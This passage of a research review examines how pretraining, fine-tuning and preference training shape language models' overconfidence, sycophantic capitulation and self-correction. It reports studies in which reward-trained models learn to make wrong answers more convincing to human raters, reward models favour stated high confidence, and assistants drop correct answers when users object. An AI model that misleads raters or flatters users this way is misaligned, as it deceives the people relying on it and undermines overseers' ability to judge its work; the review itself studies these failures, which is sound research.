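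Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 among the evidence that models trained with RLHF tend to be overconfident, possibly because the training sharpens their probabilities. To study stated confidence, they took pairs of identical responses, added a high confidence score to one and a low score to the other, and gave both to reward models. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the version with the high score, even when raters had rejected the response.

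The effect on trained models is less clear than the effect on reward models. On a test of everyday knowledge, two preference-trained models put most of their answers in the highest confidence range, while their fine-tuned predecessors used more of the scale. Leng and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. They write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but the results in their table are mixed. For Llama-3-8B, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 combinations of test and prompt. For Mistral-7B answering directly, it rose on five of six tests, but never by more than 0.02.

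Calibration error can fall while a model grows more confident, if its accuracy rises faster. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% during RLHF, and its calibration error fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error, which was about 98% before RLHF and nearly 100% after. Its stated confidence was therefore already close to the maximum after supervised fine-tuning, when almost half its answers were wrong, and RLHF increased it only slightly, at least on this test.

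A model may learn to sound certain before preference training, by imitating confident examples during fine-tuning, as nostalgebraist's account of the expert voice would suggest. A reward that favors certainty would then fail to correct this habit.

Leng and colleagues varied only the confidence number at the end of each response, so their results are indirect evidence about how reward models score corrections. A reward model that gives higher scores to "Confidence: 10" may also penalize "Wait, that was wrong". A direct test would compare scores for a wrong solution, the same solution with a correction added, and a solution that was right from the start.

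### Making wrong answers convincing

If raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, a model can earn more reward by becoming more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this happens with standard training. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then trained them further with reinforcement learning. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how people had checked code in a pilot study.

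People then judged 250 answers from each model, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. Training barely changed how often the models' answers were right, but it made people approve them more often.

| Task and reward | Increase in human approval | Wrong answers judged right: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
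| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues report that before reinforcement learning, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. People noticed the contradiction and rejected the answer. After training, the model argued consistently for its wrong choice. This matters for self-correction because a model must change direction to correct itself partway through an argument, although not every change of direction is a correction.

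These results are now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and found major bugs, which they say made the setup unrealistic and very easy for a model to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one experiment, reran it and found no support for the original claim. In a version of the critique on LessWrong, they say they don't dispute the general point that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They repeated only one experiment, so the other results aren't refuted, but the table is poor evidence of how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

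Wen and colleagues also trained models on a reward for being correct. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This fits the idea that the problem comes from what the reward measures.

### Rewarding the search for faults

Preference training does not inherently favor confidence or agreement, which is the best reply to the case against it. It reinforces whatever behavior earns a higher score, so if raters give higher scores to responses that admit mistakes, the model should admit mistakes more often.

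Two of these studies changed which responses a reward model favored. Leng and colleagues retrained their reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this cut Llama-3-8B's calibration error on GSM8K by about 6 points and raised its accuracy by almost 3. Sharma and colleagues made the Claude 2 reward model less sycophantic by adding to its input a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers.

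Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with a language model as the judge and varied the judge's grading rules. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, one set of rules emphasized the value and another emphasized its opposite. The prompt for writing the rules did not mention sycophancy, but the rules for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

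After 1,000 steps, models trained to show these values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on the opposites. Models trained to show a value agreed more than those trained on its opposite for all 20 values, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues had searched for values likely to favor agreement. Values picked at random increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Models trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately 37.9% of the time, so most of the inappropriate agreement had little to do with the value emphasized.

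Excessive agreement also doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of post-training, because newer assistants vary widely in how often they show it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 of them, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the assistants had no information about the user, their rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The developers don't publish enough about their training to show how much of this comes from the preference stage.

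OpenAI used RLHF to train critics, known as CriticGPT, that write comments on problems in code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). On code with mistakes that language models had made naturally, raters preferred the critics' comments to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. So preference training is compatible with fault-finding when raters reward it. But the critics were reviewing text they were given to criticize, and the blind spot shows that a model can find an error in such text and still leave the same error in its own reply.

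Asking models to find faults can also lead them to report faults that don't exist, as the critics sometimes did. A model that did this while revising its own work would spoil right answers. Raters can also only reward a model for finding errors they can confirm. The critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", so a model that had corrected those errors might not have been rewarded. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, which suggests that models trained to find faults could also improve the ratings used to train other models.

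## At which training stage giving way to objections appears

Older results conflict on whether base models already give way to users. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models tended to agree with opinions that users stated, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, nostalgebraist reran one of their tests, on opinions about language-technology research, with OpenAI's models. The base models showed little or no tendency to agree with the user, and only the later instruction-tuned models clearly showed one.

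Yao and colleagues, who describe both results, suspected that part of the conflict came from how researchers measure agreement. Their 13 checkpoints come from the OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral lineages, and all have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tülu-3 starts from the Llama-3.1 base model. The multiple-choice questions come from four sets: MMLU, a broad exam-style test; ARC-Challenge, on science; TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions; and a set that Sharma and colleagues had used.

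Each model answered every question first on its own and then with one added sentence, such as "I think the answer is B", which named either the right option or a wrong one. Forty templates varied who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how strongly they stated it. In separate runs, the user made the claim, or simply objected, after the model had answered.

### Gap, push and flip

A model changes its answer only if a claim moves it further than its own answer was ahead. Counting changed answers mixes these two things, so Yao and colleagues measured them separately. Let $\hat a$ be the model's answer to the question alone and $x$ the option that the claim names. The gap is the lead of $\hat a$ over $x$ in log-probability, and the push is how much of that lead the claim removes:

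$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat a) - \log p_0(x), \qquad \text{push} = \text{gap}_0 - \text{gap}_s$$

The subscript 0 stands for the question alone and $s$ for the question with the claim. A flip occurs when $x$ becomes the model's answer. This requires the push to be at least as large as the original gap, which is the model's firmness on the question.

Suppose the pencil problem has four options, and a model gives 378 a probability of 0.6 and 368 a probability of 0.2. The lead of 378 over 368 is log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. The user then says "I think the answer is 368", which gives 368 a push of 1.5. Now 368 is ahead by 0.40, and the answer changes to 368 unless one of the other two options is ahead of both. Another model gives 378 a probability of 0.95 and 368 a probability of 0.01, a lead of 4.55. The same push reduces that lead to 3.05, so 378 is still about 21 times as likely as 368.

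Counting flips would make the second model look more resistant, although the claim affected both models equally. To avoid this, Yao and colleagues sorted each model's right answers into five equal groups by how firmly the model held them, then compared models on answers held with similar firmness.

### Claims in the prompt

Post-training made every model firmer, increasing the typical lead of its answer over the runner-up by a factor of about two to twenty, depending on the lineage and the question set. Accuracy did not improve as much. It changed by at most three points on MMLU, although it rose by up to 17 on TruthfulQA. The released models typically gave their answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. Greater size did not have the same effect, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 base model was less firm than the 8-billion-parameter Instruct model.

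The post-trained models flipped their answers less often than their base models when the prompt contained a wrong claim, even though the claim pushed them no less. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models in six families. According to Yao and colleagues, it also found that instruction tuning mainly makes models firmer in their answers, rather than reducing how much a wrong claim pushes them.

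A low rate of changed answers can also come from a model that keeps its wrong answers when users correct it. If the second model in the example had given 0.95 to 368 and 0.01 to 378, a user who named the right answer with a push of 1.5 would have failed to correct it.

Yao and colleagues also found that base models already give different weight to different sources. They compared ten pairs of claim types, such as a claim from a professor and one from a stranger who is almost always wrong, and checked whether each base model and its released descendant ranked the pair in the same order. The rankings matched in 196 of 200 cases. In the base models, a professor's statement or the user's own opinion moved the answer by about one unit of log-probability more than a sentence that only mentioned the option. Post-training widened this gap to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral,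 but it stayed roughly the same in the models built on Llama-3.1.

This is good evidence that post-training did not create the response to claims in the prompt, but weaker evidence that base models judge credibility. Only one of the ten comparisons sets a credible source against a discredited one, and three require only that a claim move the models more than a bare mention of an option does. The mention "One of the listed options is B" moved the models at least half as far as a professor saying that the answer was B. The user's insistence moved them further than the professor did, which is hard to explain if they were responding to expertise.

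In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions in a model's internal states that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. In Olmo 3, these directions formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished assistant. This shows that the model represents flattery early, which it would need to do to predict text about flatterers, but not that the base model gives way to objections.

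Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They gave models misleading cues, including a casual hint, a wrongly labeled example and a fake earlier answer from the assistant. Base models generally gave way much less than their post-trained versions, and Gupta and colleagues attribute giving way largely to post-training. Yao and colleagues say this matches their own flip rates, but it can match only the rates they measured in conversation, because their post-trained models flipped less than the base models when the prompt contained a single claim. The fake earlier answer makes part of Gupta and colleagues' test resemble a conversation, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. For plain hints, the studies still seem to disagree.

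### Objections after the model has answered

In conversation, post-training had a much clearer effect. Yao and colleagues let each model answer and then replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or an alternative answer. They counted how often the model gave up a correct answer.

Every post-trained checkpoint dropped correct answers after objections more often than its base model did, at every level of firmness. The Llama-3.1 and Mistral base models dropped at most 20% of their correct answers at any level, and the Qwen2.5 base model exceeded 20% only on the least firm two-fifths of its answers. All three almost never dropped their firmest answers. The released models dropped between 6% and 52% of their firmest answers and more than half of their least firm ones. Llama-3.1 Instruct dropped nearly all of its least firm answers.

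Capitulation was already present after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In Tülu-3, the SFT checkpoint gave way more than any later one, and preference training with DPO reduced capitulation. In OLMo-2, capitulation increased from SFT to DPO and again in the final model. Preference training therefore can't be the only source of capitulation, and it can either reduce or increase it.

The evidence that giving way starts at SFT is narrow, because only Tülu-3, of the models Yao and colleagues tested, has both a usable base model and an SFT checkpoint. They had to leave out the OLMo-2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. For Llama-3.1 Instruct, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, they tested no checkpoint between the base and the released model.

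SFT may also pass on the effects of other models' preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* points out that much of the SFT data in open models comes from leading commercial models, which had already been through preference training. A model that imitates their apologies could learn to give way to objections without being trained on preference pairs.

The post-trained models gave way far more often when the user's reply named a wrong option ("I think the answer is B"). The same sentence flipped 12% to 52% of their right answers when it was in the prompt and 61% to 100% when it came as a reply. The table shows the results for the fifth of MMLU answers that each model was most confident in.

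| Model | Firmest right answers that flipped to the user's option |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 base | About half |
| Llama-3.1 Instruct | Nearly all |
| Tülu-3, all stages | A third to three quarters |
| OLMo-2, SFT and later | All |
| Mistral base | None |
| Mistral Instruct | Nearly all |
| Qwen2.5 base | More than a quarter |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | About a quarter |

Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that responded to evidence would change a firm answer less often than a loose one. That description fits most of the post-trained models. But the table also limits the claim that base models don't capitulate. The Llama-3.1 base model flipped on about half of its answers, whether they were firm or loose, and the Qwen2.5 base model gave way more than its Instruct version on firm answers. The objections that the base models resisted were mostly those that offered no alternative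 answer.

Even that resistance may have little to do with whether the model judges its answer correct. A base model that sees its own answer "C" earlier in the text may write "C" again because repetition is common in text. An objection that names an alternative gives it another letter to copy, while "Are you sure?" does not. Yao and colleagues looked only at the letter in the answer position, so they couldn't tell whether the model had judged its earlier answer correct or just copied it.

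In the same design, the models answered with a single letter, could not reason first, and faced only one objection. A model that works through the problem again before it replies might behave quite differently. The tests with larger models covered firmness and push, but not capitulation.

### When preference training makes it worse

DPO reduced capitulation in Tülu-3, but *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that it increased capitulation in Olmo 3. The researchers selected 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to claims that a textbook or an expert disagreed. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct version of Olmo 3 abandoned 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after DPO. Reinforcement learning on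 checkable answers left the rate about the same.

The preference data contained almost no examples that could directly teach a model to give way to objections. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a user's false premise, that response was preferred only 10.6% of the time. These data don't fit the usual explanation that raters reward agreement.

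Blank and colleagues trace the effect to the models that wrote the responses. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred response and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger model was 22.5 times as likely to drop a right answer when challenged. If one model $C$ writes every preferred response $y$ and another model $R$ writes every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

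$$r(y) = \log \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

DPO then moves the trained model toward $C$ and away from $R$ in general, including in habits that no single example displays.

Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on the same prompts, with a different pair of writers supplying the preferred and rejected responses for each. The logarithm of the ratio between the rates at which the two writers gave way to objections accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Training only on the Qwen3 pairs produced a model that gave way 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's responses were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

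The swap shows that the direction of the preference matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that capitulation itself passes from one model to the other. The two models that wrote each pair came from the same family, and the larger one usually capitulated more, so a difference in size or quality could produce much the same correlation. A rate of 0.6% also doesn't necessarily indicate good judgment, since a model that ignored the user would score well too.

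The study helps explain why preference training has different effects in different lineages. Tülu-3's developers had a GPT model choose between responses from a varied pool of models, and Blank and colleagues, like Yao and colleagues, saw capitulation fall slightly during preference training. When Blank and colleagues repeated the training with responses from the two Qwen3 models instead, capitulation more than doubled. They also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the preferred responses alone, which produced less than half the increase that DPO did. The rest of the increase seems to depend on the contrast between the preferred and rejected responses.

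### Evidence that base models give way too

Two studies find that base models readily give way in conversation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tested base models and later checkpoints from three families on math and medical questions. When a model answered correctly, the user argued against the answer in four increasingly elaborate ways, the last of which cited a source. The paper also reran the opinion test by Perez and colleagues, in which a user describes their views and asks the model to choose between two positions. All figures are percentages.

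| Test and model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers dropped, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Right answers dropped, Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Right answers dropped, Tülu-3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agreement with opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Agreement with opinions, Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
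| Agreement with opinions, Tülu-3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

The base model in the Tülu-3 rows, Llama-3.1, dropped 59% of its right answers. The same model dropped at most 20% when Yao and colleagues asked whether it was sure. The questions and scoring also differed, but the most obvious difference is that the user here gave reasons. A false argument with a citation looks more like evidence than "I don't think that's right" does, which may be why the base model dropped more right answers here, though neither study tested this explanation.

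The same difference may explain why DPO had unequal effects on Olmo 3. Argued rebuttals already overturned 60.5% of right answers after SFT, and DPO raised that by about three points. The challenges that Blank and colleagues used overturned 12% after SFT, and DPO raised that by 20 points.

On questions of opinion, a neutral model would agree with the user 50% of the time, so all three base models leaned toward the user's view before any post-training. This supports Perez and colleagues more than nostalgebraist. However, these models differ from OpenAI's older ones, and at least some newer base models were trained on assistant-style text.

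Comparing only the base and SFT checkpoints can also mislead about SFT's effect. SmolLM3 had an extra stage of midtraining before SFT, after which it dropped only 24.5% of its right answers. SFT then more than doubled that rate, to 53.4%, but it seems to have reduced capitulation if the midtraining checkpoint is left out, because the base model's rate was higher still.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed many more models, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, most of them from pretraining. They didn't let the model choose its first answer. They gave it a short moral account, such as one by a narrator who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and wrote the assistant's verdict themselves, sometimes "wrong" and sometimes "acceptable". The user then stated the opposite opinion or made a neutral remark. Their measure of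 capitulation is

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\left[\text{flip}(r, \text{opposing}) - \text{flip}(r, \text{neutral})\right]$$

where $r$ is the verdict they supplied and $\text{flip}$ is the probability that the model abandons it. Subtracting the neutral case matters because models also abandon these verdicts without any pressure.

In most lineages, capitulation appeared before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, $S$ rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of midtraining, just after instruction data entered the mix. K2-Horizon 3.7B capitulated from its first measured checkpoint. Apertus 8B behaved more like the models that Yao and colleagues tested, with $S$ rising from 0.10 in the base model to 0.27 after SFT. Across 29 lineages, $S$ typically changed by 0.11 between the base and released models, in either direction.

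The Olmo 3 result suggests that the kind of data can matter more than the name of the stage, since midtraining still uses next-token prediction. It doesn't establish that instruction data cause capitulation. Apertus also had instruction-style text in its pretraining mix, but its capitulation stayed low until SFT, and Huang and Cai acknowledge that several things change at once between checkpoints.

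Their base models may have given way more easily because they had not reached the verdict themselves. At the end of its first stage of pretraining, Olmo 3 7B abandoned the supplied verdict 46% of the time even after a neutral remark. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without help. The number of options could also matter. If a verdict can only be "wrong" or "acceptable", objecting to one implies the other. Yao and colleagues noted an exception to their result that fits this idea, since base models held their answers less well on the set with only two options.

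Huang and Cai also asked which verdicts a model abandons, and here post-training mattered far more. Even when a base model capitulated often, its pattern was little help in predicting where the released model would do so. For Tülu-3 8B, using the model's own checkpoint after DPO as a predictor removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a different assistant built on the same base removed 19%. In the peanut case, two assistants built on the same base model reacted differently to the opposing opinion, which raised the chance of a flip from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3 but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's Llama-3.1 Instruct.

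The remaining result that seems to show capitulation in base models probably comes from post-trained models. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) reports that after a mild objection, Gemma-3-4B abandoned 40.7% of its correct answers and Llama-3.2-3B abandoned 51.7%. Yao and colleagues describe these as base models, but in Genadi and colleagues' tables "base" means a model run without intervention on its internal states. The sample replies ("You are correct to question me! My apologies.") are also typical of a post-trained assistant.

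### Changing an answer with and without evidence

Giving way to an objection can look the same as self-correction, because the model replaces its first answer in both cases. The difference is how well the change is justified. If a model answers 368 for 17 × 24, then recomputes and gets 408, it has a reason to change its answer. It has almost no reason to change 408 to 368 because the user sounds doubtful.

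An objection without a reason still carries a little information, since users presumably object more often when an answer is wrong. If they object to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a model's 60% confidence in its answer should fall to about 27% after an objection, making it sensible to look for another answer, while 95% confidence should fall only to about 83%, so the model should keep its answer. The fault is therefore giving way regardless of confidence, and a test that counts only how often a model abandons right answers can't distinguish a model that weighs objections from one that always gives way.

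Genadi and colleagues report that on TruthfulQA, the objection turned 21% of all Gemma-3-4B's answers from right to wrong and 11% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by ten points. About 52% of the model's initial answers were right, which means it was more likely to abandon a right answer (roughly 40% of them) than to correct a wrong one (23%).

More knowledge wouldn't necessarily stop a model from giving way to objections. When Genadi and colleagues shifted Gemma's internal states in a direction associated with truthfulness, both its first and second answers became more accurate, but it dropped correct answers about as often as before. Shifting a few attention heads (the parts of the network that pass information between tokens) away from a separate "sycophancy" direction cut the rate of dropped correct answers from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. A model's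 knowledge and its response to doubt seem to be at least partly separate.

Giving way to objections may also partly explain why self-correction prompts can make answers worse. An assistant that has learned to respond to doubt by apologizing and changing its answer could do the same when told to review its work, even though no user has disagreed. This might partly explain why GPT-3.5 abandoned so many right answers on CommonSenseQA. Researchers could test this by giving the same review instruction to a base model, its SFT checkpoint and its released version, then counting how many right answers each one makes wrong and how many wrong answers it corrects.

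## Teaching revision with reinforcement learning

Post-training can make a model's revisions worse, but developers can also use it to reward good ones. Such training may depend on abilities the model gained in pretraining.

### Why examples of corrections fall short

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind first fine-tuned a model on examples of corrections. Their setup has two turns. The model solves a problem, then receives an instruction saying that its solution might contain an error, which it should correct. The instruction is the same whether the solution is right or wrong. An automatic checker scores the answers during training, but at test time the model has to judge its solution without the checker.

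Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve problems from MATH, a set of competition math problems, and revise its answers. They turned its output into training examples in two ways. STaR, an existing method, kept only cases where the model changed a wrong answer to a right one, and ran three rounds of generating examples and training on them. Pair-SFT paired a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem, as if the model had revised it. Kumar and colleagues also tried each method with extra examples in which both answers were right. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns are shares of the right and wrong first answers, respectively.

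| Training | First accuracy | Accuracy after revision | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 30.0 | 9.7 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 35.4 | 12.1 |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 6.9 | 11.3 |
| Pair-SFT, with right-to-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |

Every STaR training example changed the answer, so the model had no examples of keeping one, and it changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones. Adding examples in which both the first and revised answers were right prevented most of these errors, but also halved the number of wrong answers the model corrected. With the same addition to Pair-SFT, revision no longer corrected any wrong answers or made any right ones wrong.

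One of the two causes Kumar and colleagues identify is what they call behavior collapse, in which the model learns to write a good first answer and then barely edit it. When they compared each model's first and second answers, the fine-tuned models had often made no edits, while the original model had sometimes rewritten large parts.

The other cause is that the mistakes in the training examples come from the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes which mistakes it makes. As Pair-SFT training went on, the model corrected more of a fixed set of old wrong answers but fewer of its current ones. Similarly, after Pair-SFT on code, Gemini 1.0 Pro could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%, but its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3% when it revised its own programs. This is exposure bias again, since the model trains on text that it would no longer write.

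These results apply to fine-tuning on a model's own output. Tsui greatly reduced the blind spot by fine-tuning on a reasoning model's traces, so examples from a more capable model can apparently teach some correction, at least of injected errors.

### Rewarding improvement between attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its current mistakes, but it doesn't prevent behavior collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved, but the second improved no more than the first. A model can earn the full reward either by correcting a wrong first answer or by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

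Their method, SCoRe, makes repetition less rewarding in two stages. Stage one rewards the second answer $y_2$ and penalizes any change in how the model writes its first answer $y_1$ to the problem $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(y_2)\,] - \beta_2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y_1 \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)\big)$$

The reward $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Because the penalty keeps the first answers about as good as they were, the model can increase its reward only by revising better.

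Stage two rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement (there is also the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model):

$$r(y_1) + r(y_2) + \alpha\,\big[\,r(y_2) - r(y_1)\,\big]$$

With $\alpha = 2$ in the pencil problem, a model that answers 368 and then 378 gets a reward of 3, one that answers 378 twice gets 2, one that answers 368 twice gets 0, and one that changes 378 to 368 gets −1.

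With the bonus, a wrong answer followed by a correction earns more reward than two right answers, but the model doesn't seem to have learned to make mistakes on purpose. Its first answers were right 60.0% of the time both with the bonus and without it.

The next table gives the results as numbers of problems. The programming test is HumanEval, and Kumar and colleagues trained the model for that test on a different set of programming problems.

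| Test and model | First answers right | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 263 of 500 | 79 | 23 | 207 |
| MATH, after SCoRe | 300 of 500 | 7 | 29 | 322 |
| HumanEval, Gemini 1.0 Pro | 88 of 164 | 8 | 13 | 93 |
| HumanEval, after SCoRe | 86 of 164 | 5 | 25 | 106 |

On MATH, revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points before the training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Almost all of that improvement came from leaving right answers alone, since the number of wrong answers it corrected rose only from 23 to 29. The model had fewer wrong answers left to correct, so the share it corrected rose from 9.7% to 14.5%, even though the remaining ones were probably harder. On HumanEval, the number of corrections nearly doubled.

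*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) divides a model's behavior into deciding whether to revise and generating the new text, and argues that reinforcement learning mainly improves the decision. The MATH result fits this argument, but the HumanEval result fits it less well because the model also got better at repair there.

Both stages seem to matter, although the evidence for each is thin. Revision raised accuracy on MATH by 4.4 points with the full method, by 2.2 without stage one, and by 2.6 without the bonus. Each drop amounts to about ten problems. Rewarding only single answers, as most reinforcement learning on checkable answers does, produced the best first answers (61.8% correct), but revision then lowered accuracy to 59.4%.

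Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with a majority vote that used the same number of solutions. With 32 solutions per problem, voting on fresh attempts alone raised accuracy by 7.4 points. When half of the 32 were revisions, voting raised it by 10.5 points, so the trained model's revisions helped more than additional attempts did.

Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which the SCoRe paper calls "base models", were released assistants that already followed instructions. The paper therefore shows that further post-training can repair the revisions of a post-trained model, but not how the method would work on a model that has only been pretrained.

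### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering and rewarded it for correct final answers and for using the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that reflection and verification developed through reinforcement learning alone.

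For each question, the training algorithm, GRPO, samples 16 responses and compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose 4 of 16 responses to the pencil problem end in the right answer, 378. Without the reward for format, those four get an $A$ of about +1.73 and the other twelve get about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in a right response, so if one of the four contains 398, then "Wait", then 408, the "Wait" becomes more likely too. Training can't reinforce correction if none of the responses contains one.

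During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer, and at one point it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often in its reflections. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment", a phrase from an intermediate version of the model, which stopped partway through an equation, wrote that it had reached an aha moment, and started over. *DeepSeek-R1* presents the change as the model's own discovery, since nobody had taught it how to reason.

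The paper does not establish how often DeepSeek-V3-Base reflected before this training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the model on 500 MATH questions and found a fair number of reflections. In a response about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking", tried again and reached a correct formula. Nearly all the other base models they tested also produced reflections.

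They counted reflection generously, since a question qualified if at least one of eight responses showed it. They tried to exclude false alarms by requiring both a keyword and another model's judgment. They left "wait" off the keyword list because it often appeared without real reflection. For the same reason, the rise of "wait" in R1-Zero is weaker evidence of self-correction.

Liu and colleagues question two other signs of progress, the first of which is longer responses. Common versions of GRPO divide each response's contribution to training by its length, so each token of a wrong answer with 2,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty given to each token of a wrong answer with 200. This favors long wrong answers. When Liu and colleagues removed that division and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, a small model's wrong answers became much shorter while its accuracy held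 up. Responses can therefore grow longer partly because of the algorithm.

The choice of prompt can also exaggerate the gain from reinforcement learning. The prompt that DeepSeek used suits some base models badly. With it, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.9% on five math tests, compared with 33.1% when it received only the question. Reinforcement learning raised the average to about 40% in both cases. The training therefore added about 32 points with DeepSeek's prompt, but most of that gain only restored what the model could already do when given the question alone.

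Reflection also had no reliable link to accuracy. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without. A model may reflect mainly when it is already likely to answer wrongly, so this comparison can't show whether reflection helps. The next section covers experiments that can.

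*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces the word "Wait" through successive stages of training, cites a report that self-verification emerged during reinforcement learning in a model with around a trillion parameters. It notes that the report doesn't give how often the base model already used "Wait". Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the behavior was new or had only become more common.

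### Two base models, one training method

If reinforcement learning only strengthens habits a model already has, models with different habits should respond differently to the same training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) tested this on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

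Two small base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen ended at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

Before the training, Qwen already verified (checked a result), backtracked (gave up an approach that wasn't working), set subgoals, and worked backward from the target more often than Llama, which rarely did any of these. Making the model larger wasn't enough to produce the missing behaviors, since even the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 seldom backtracked.

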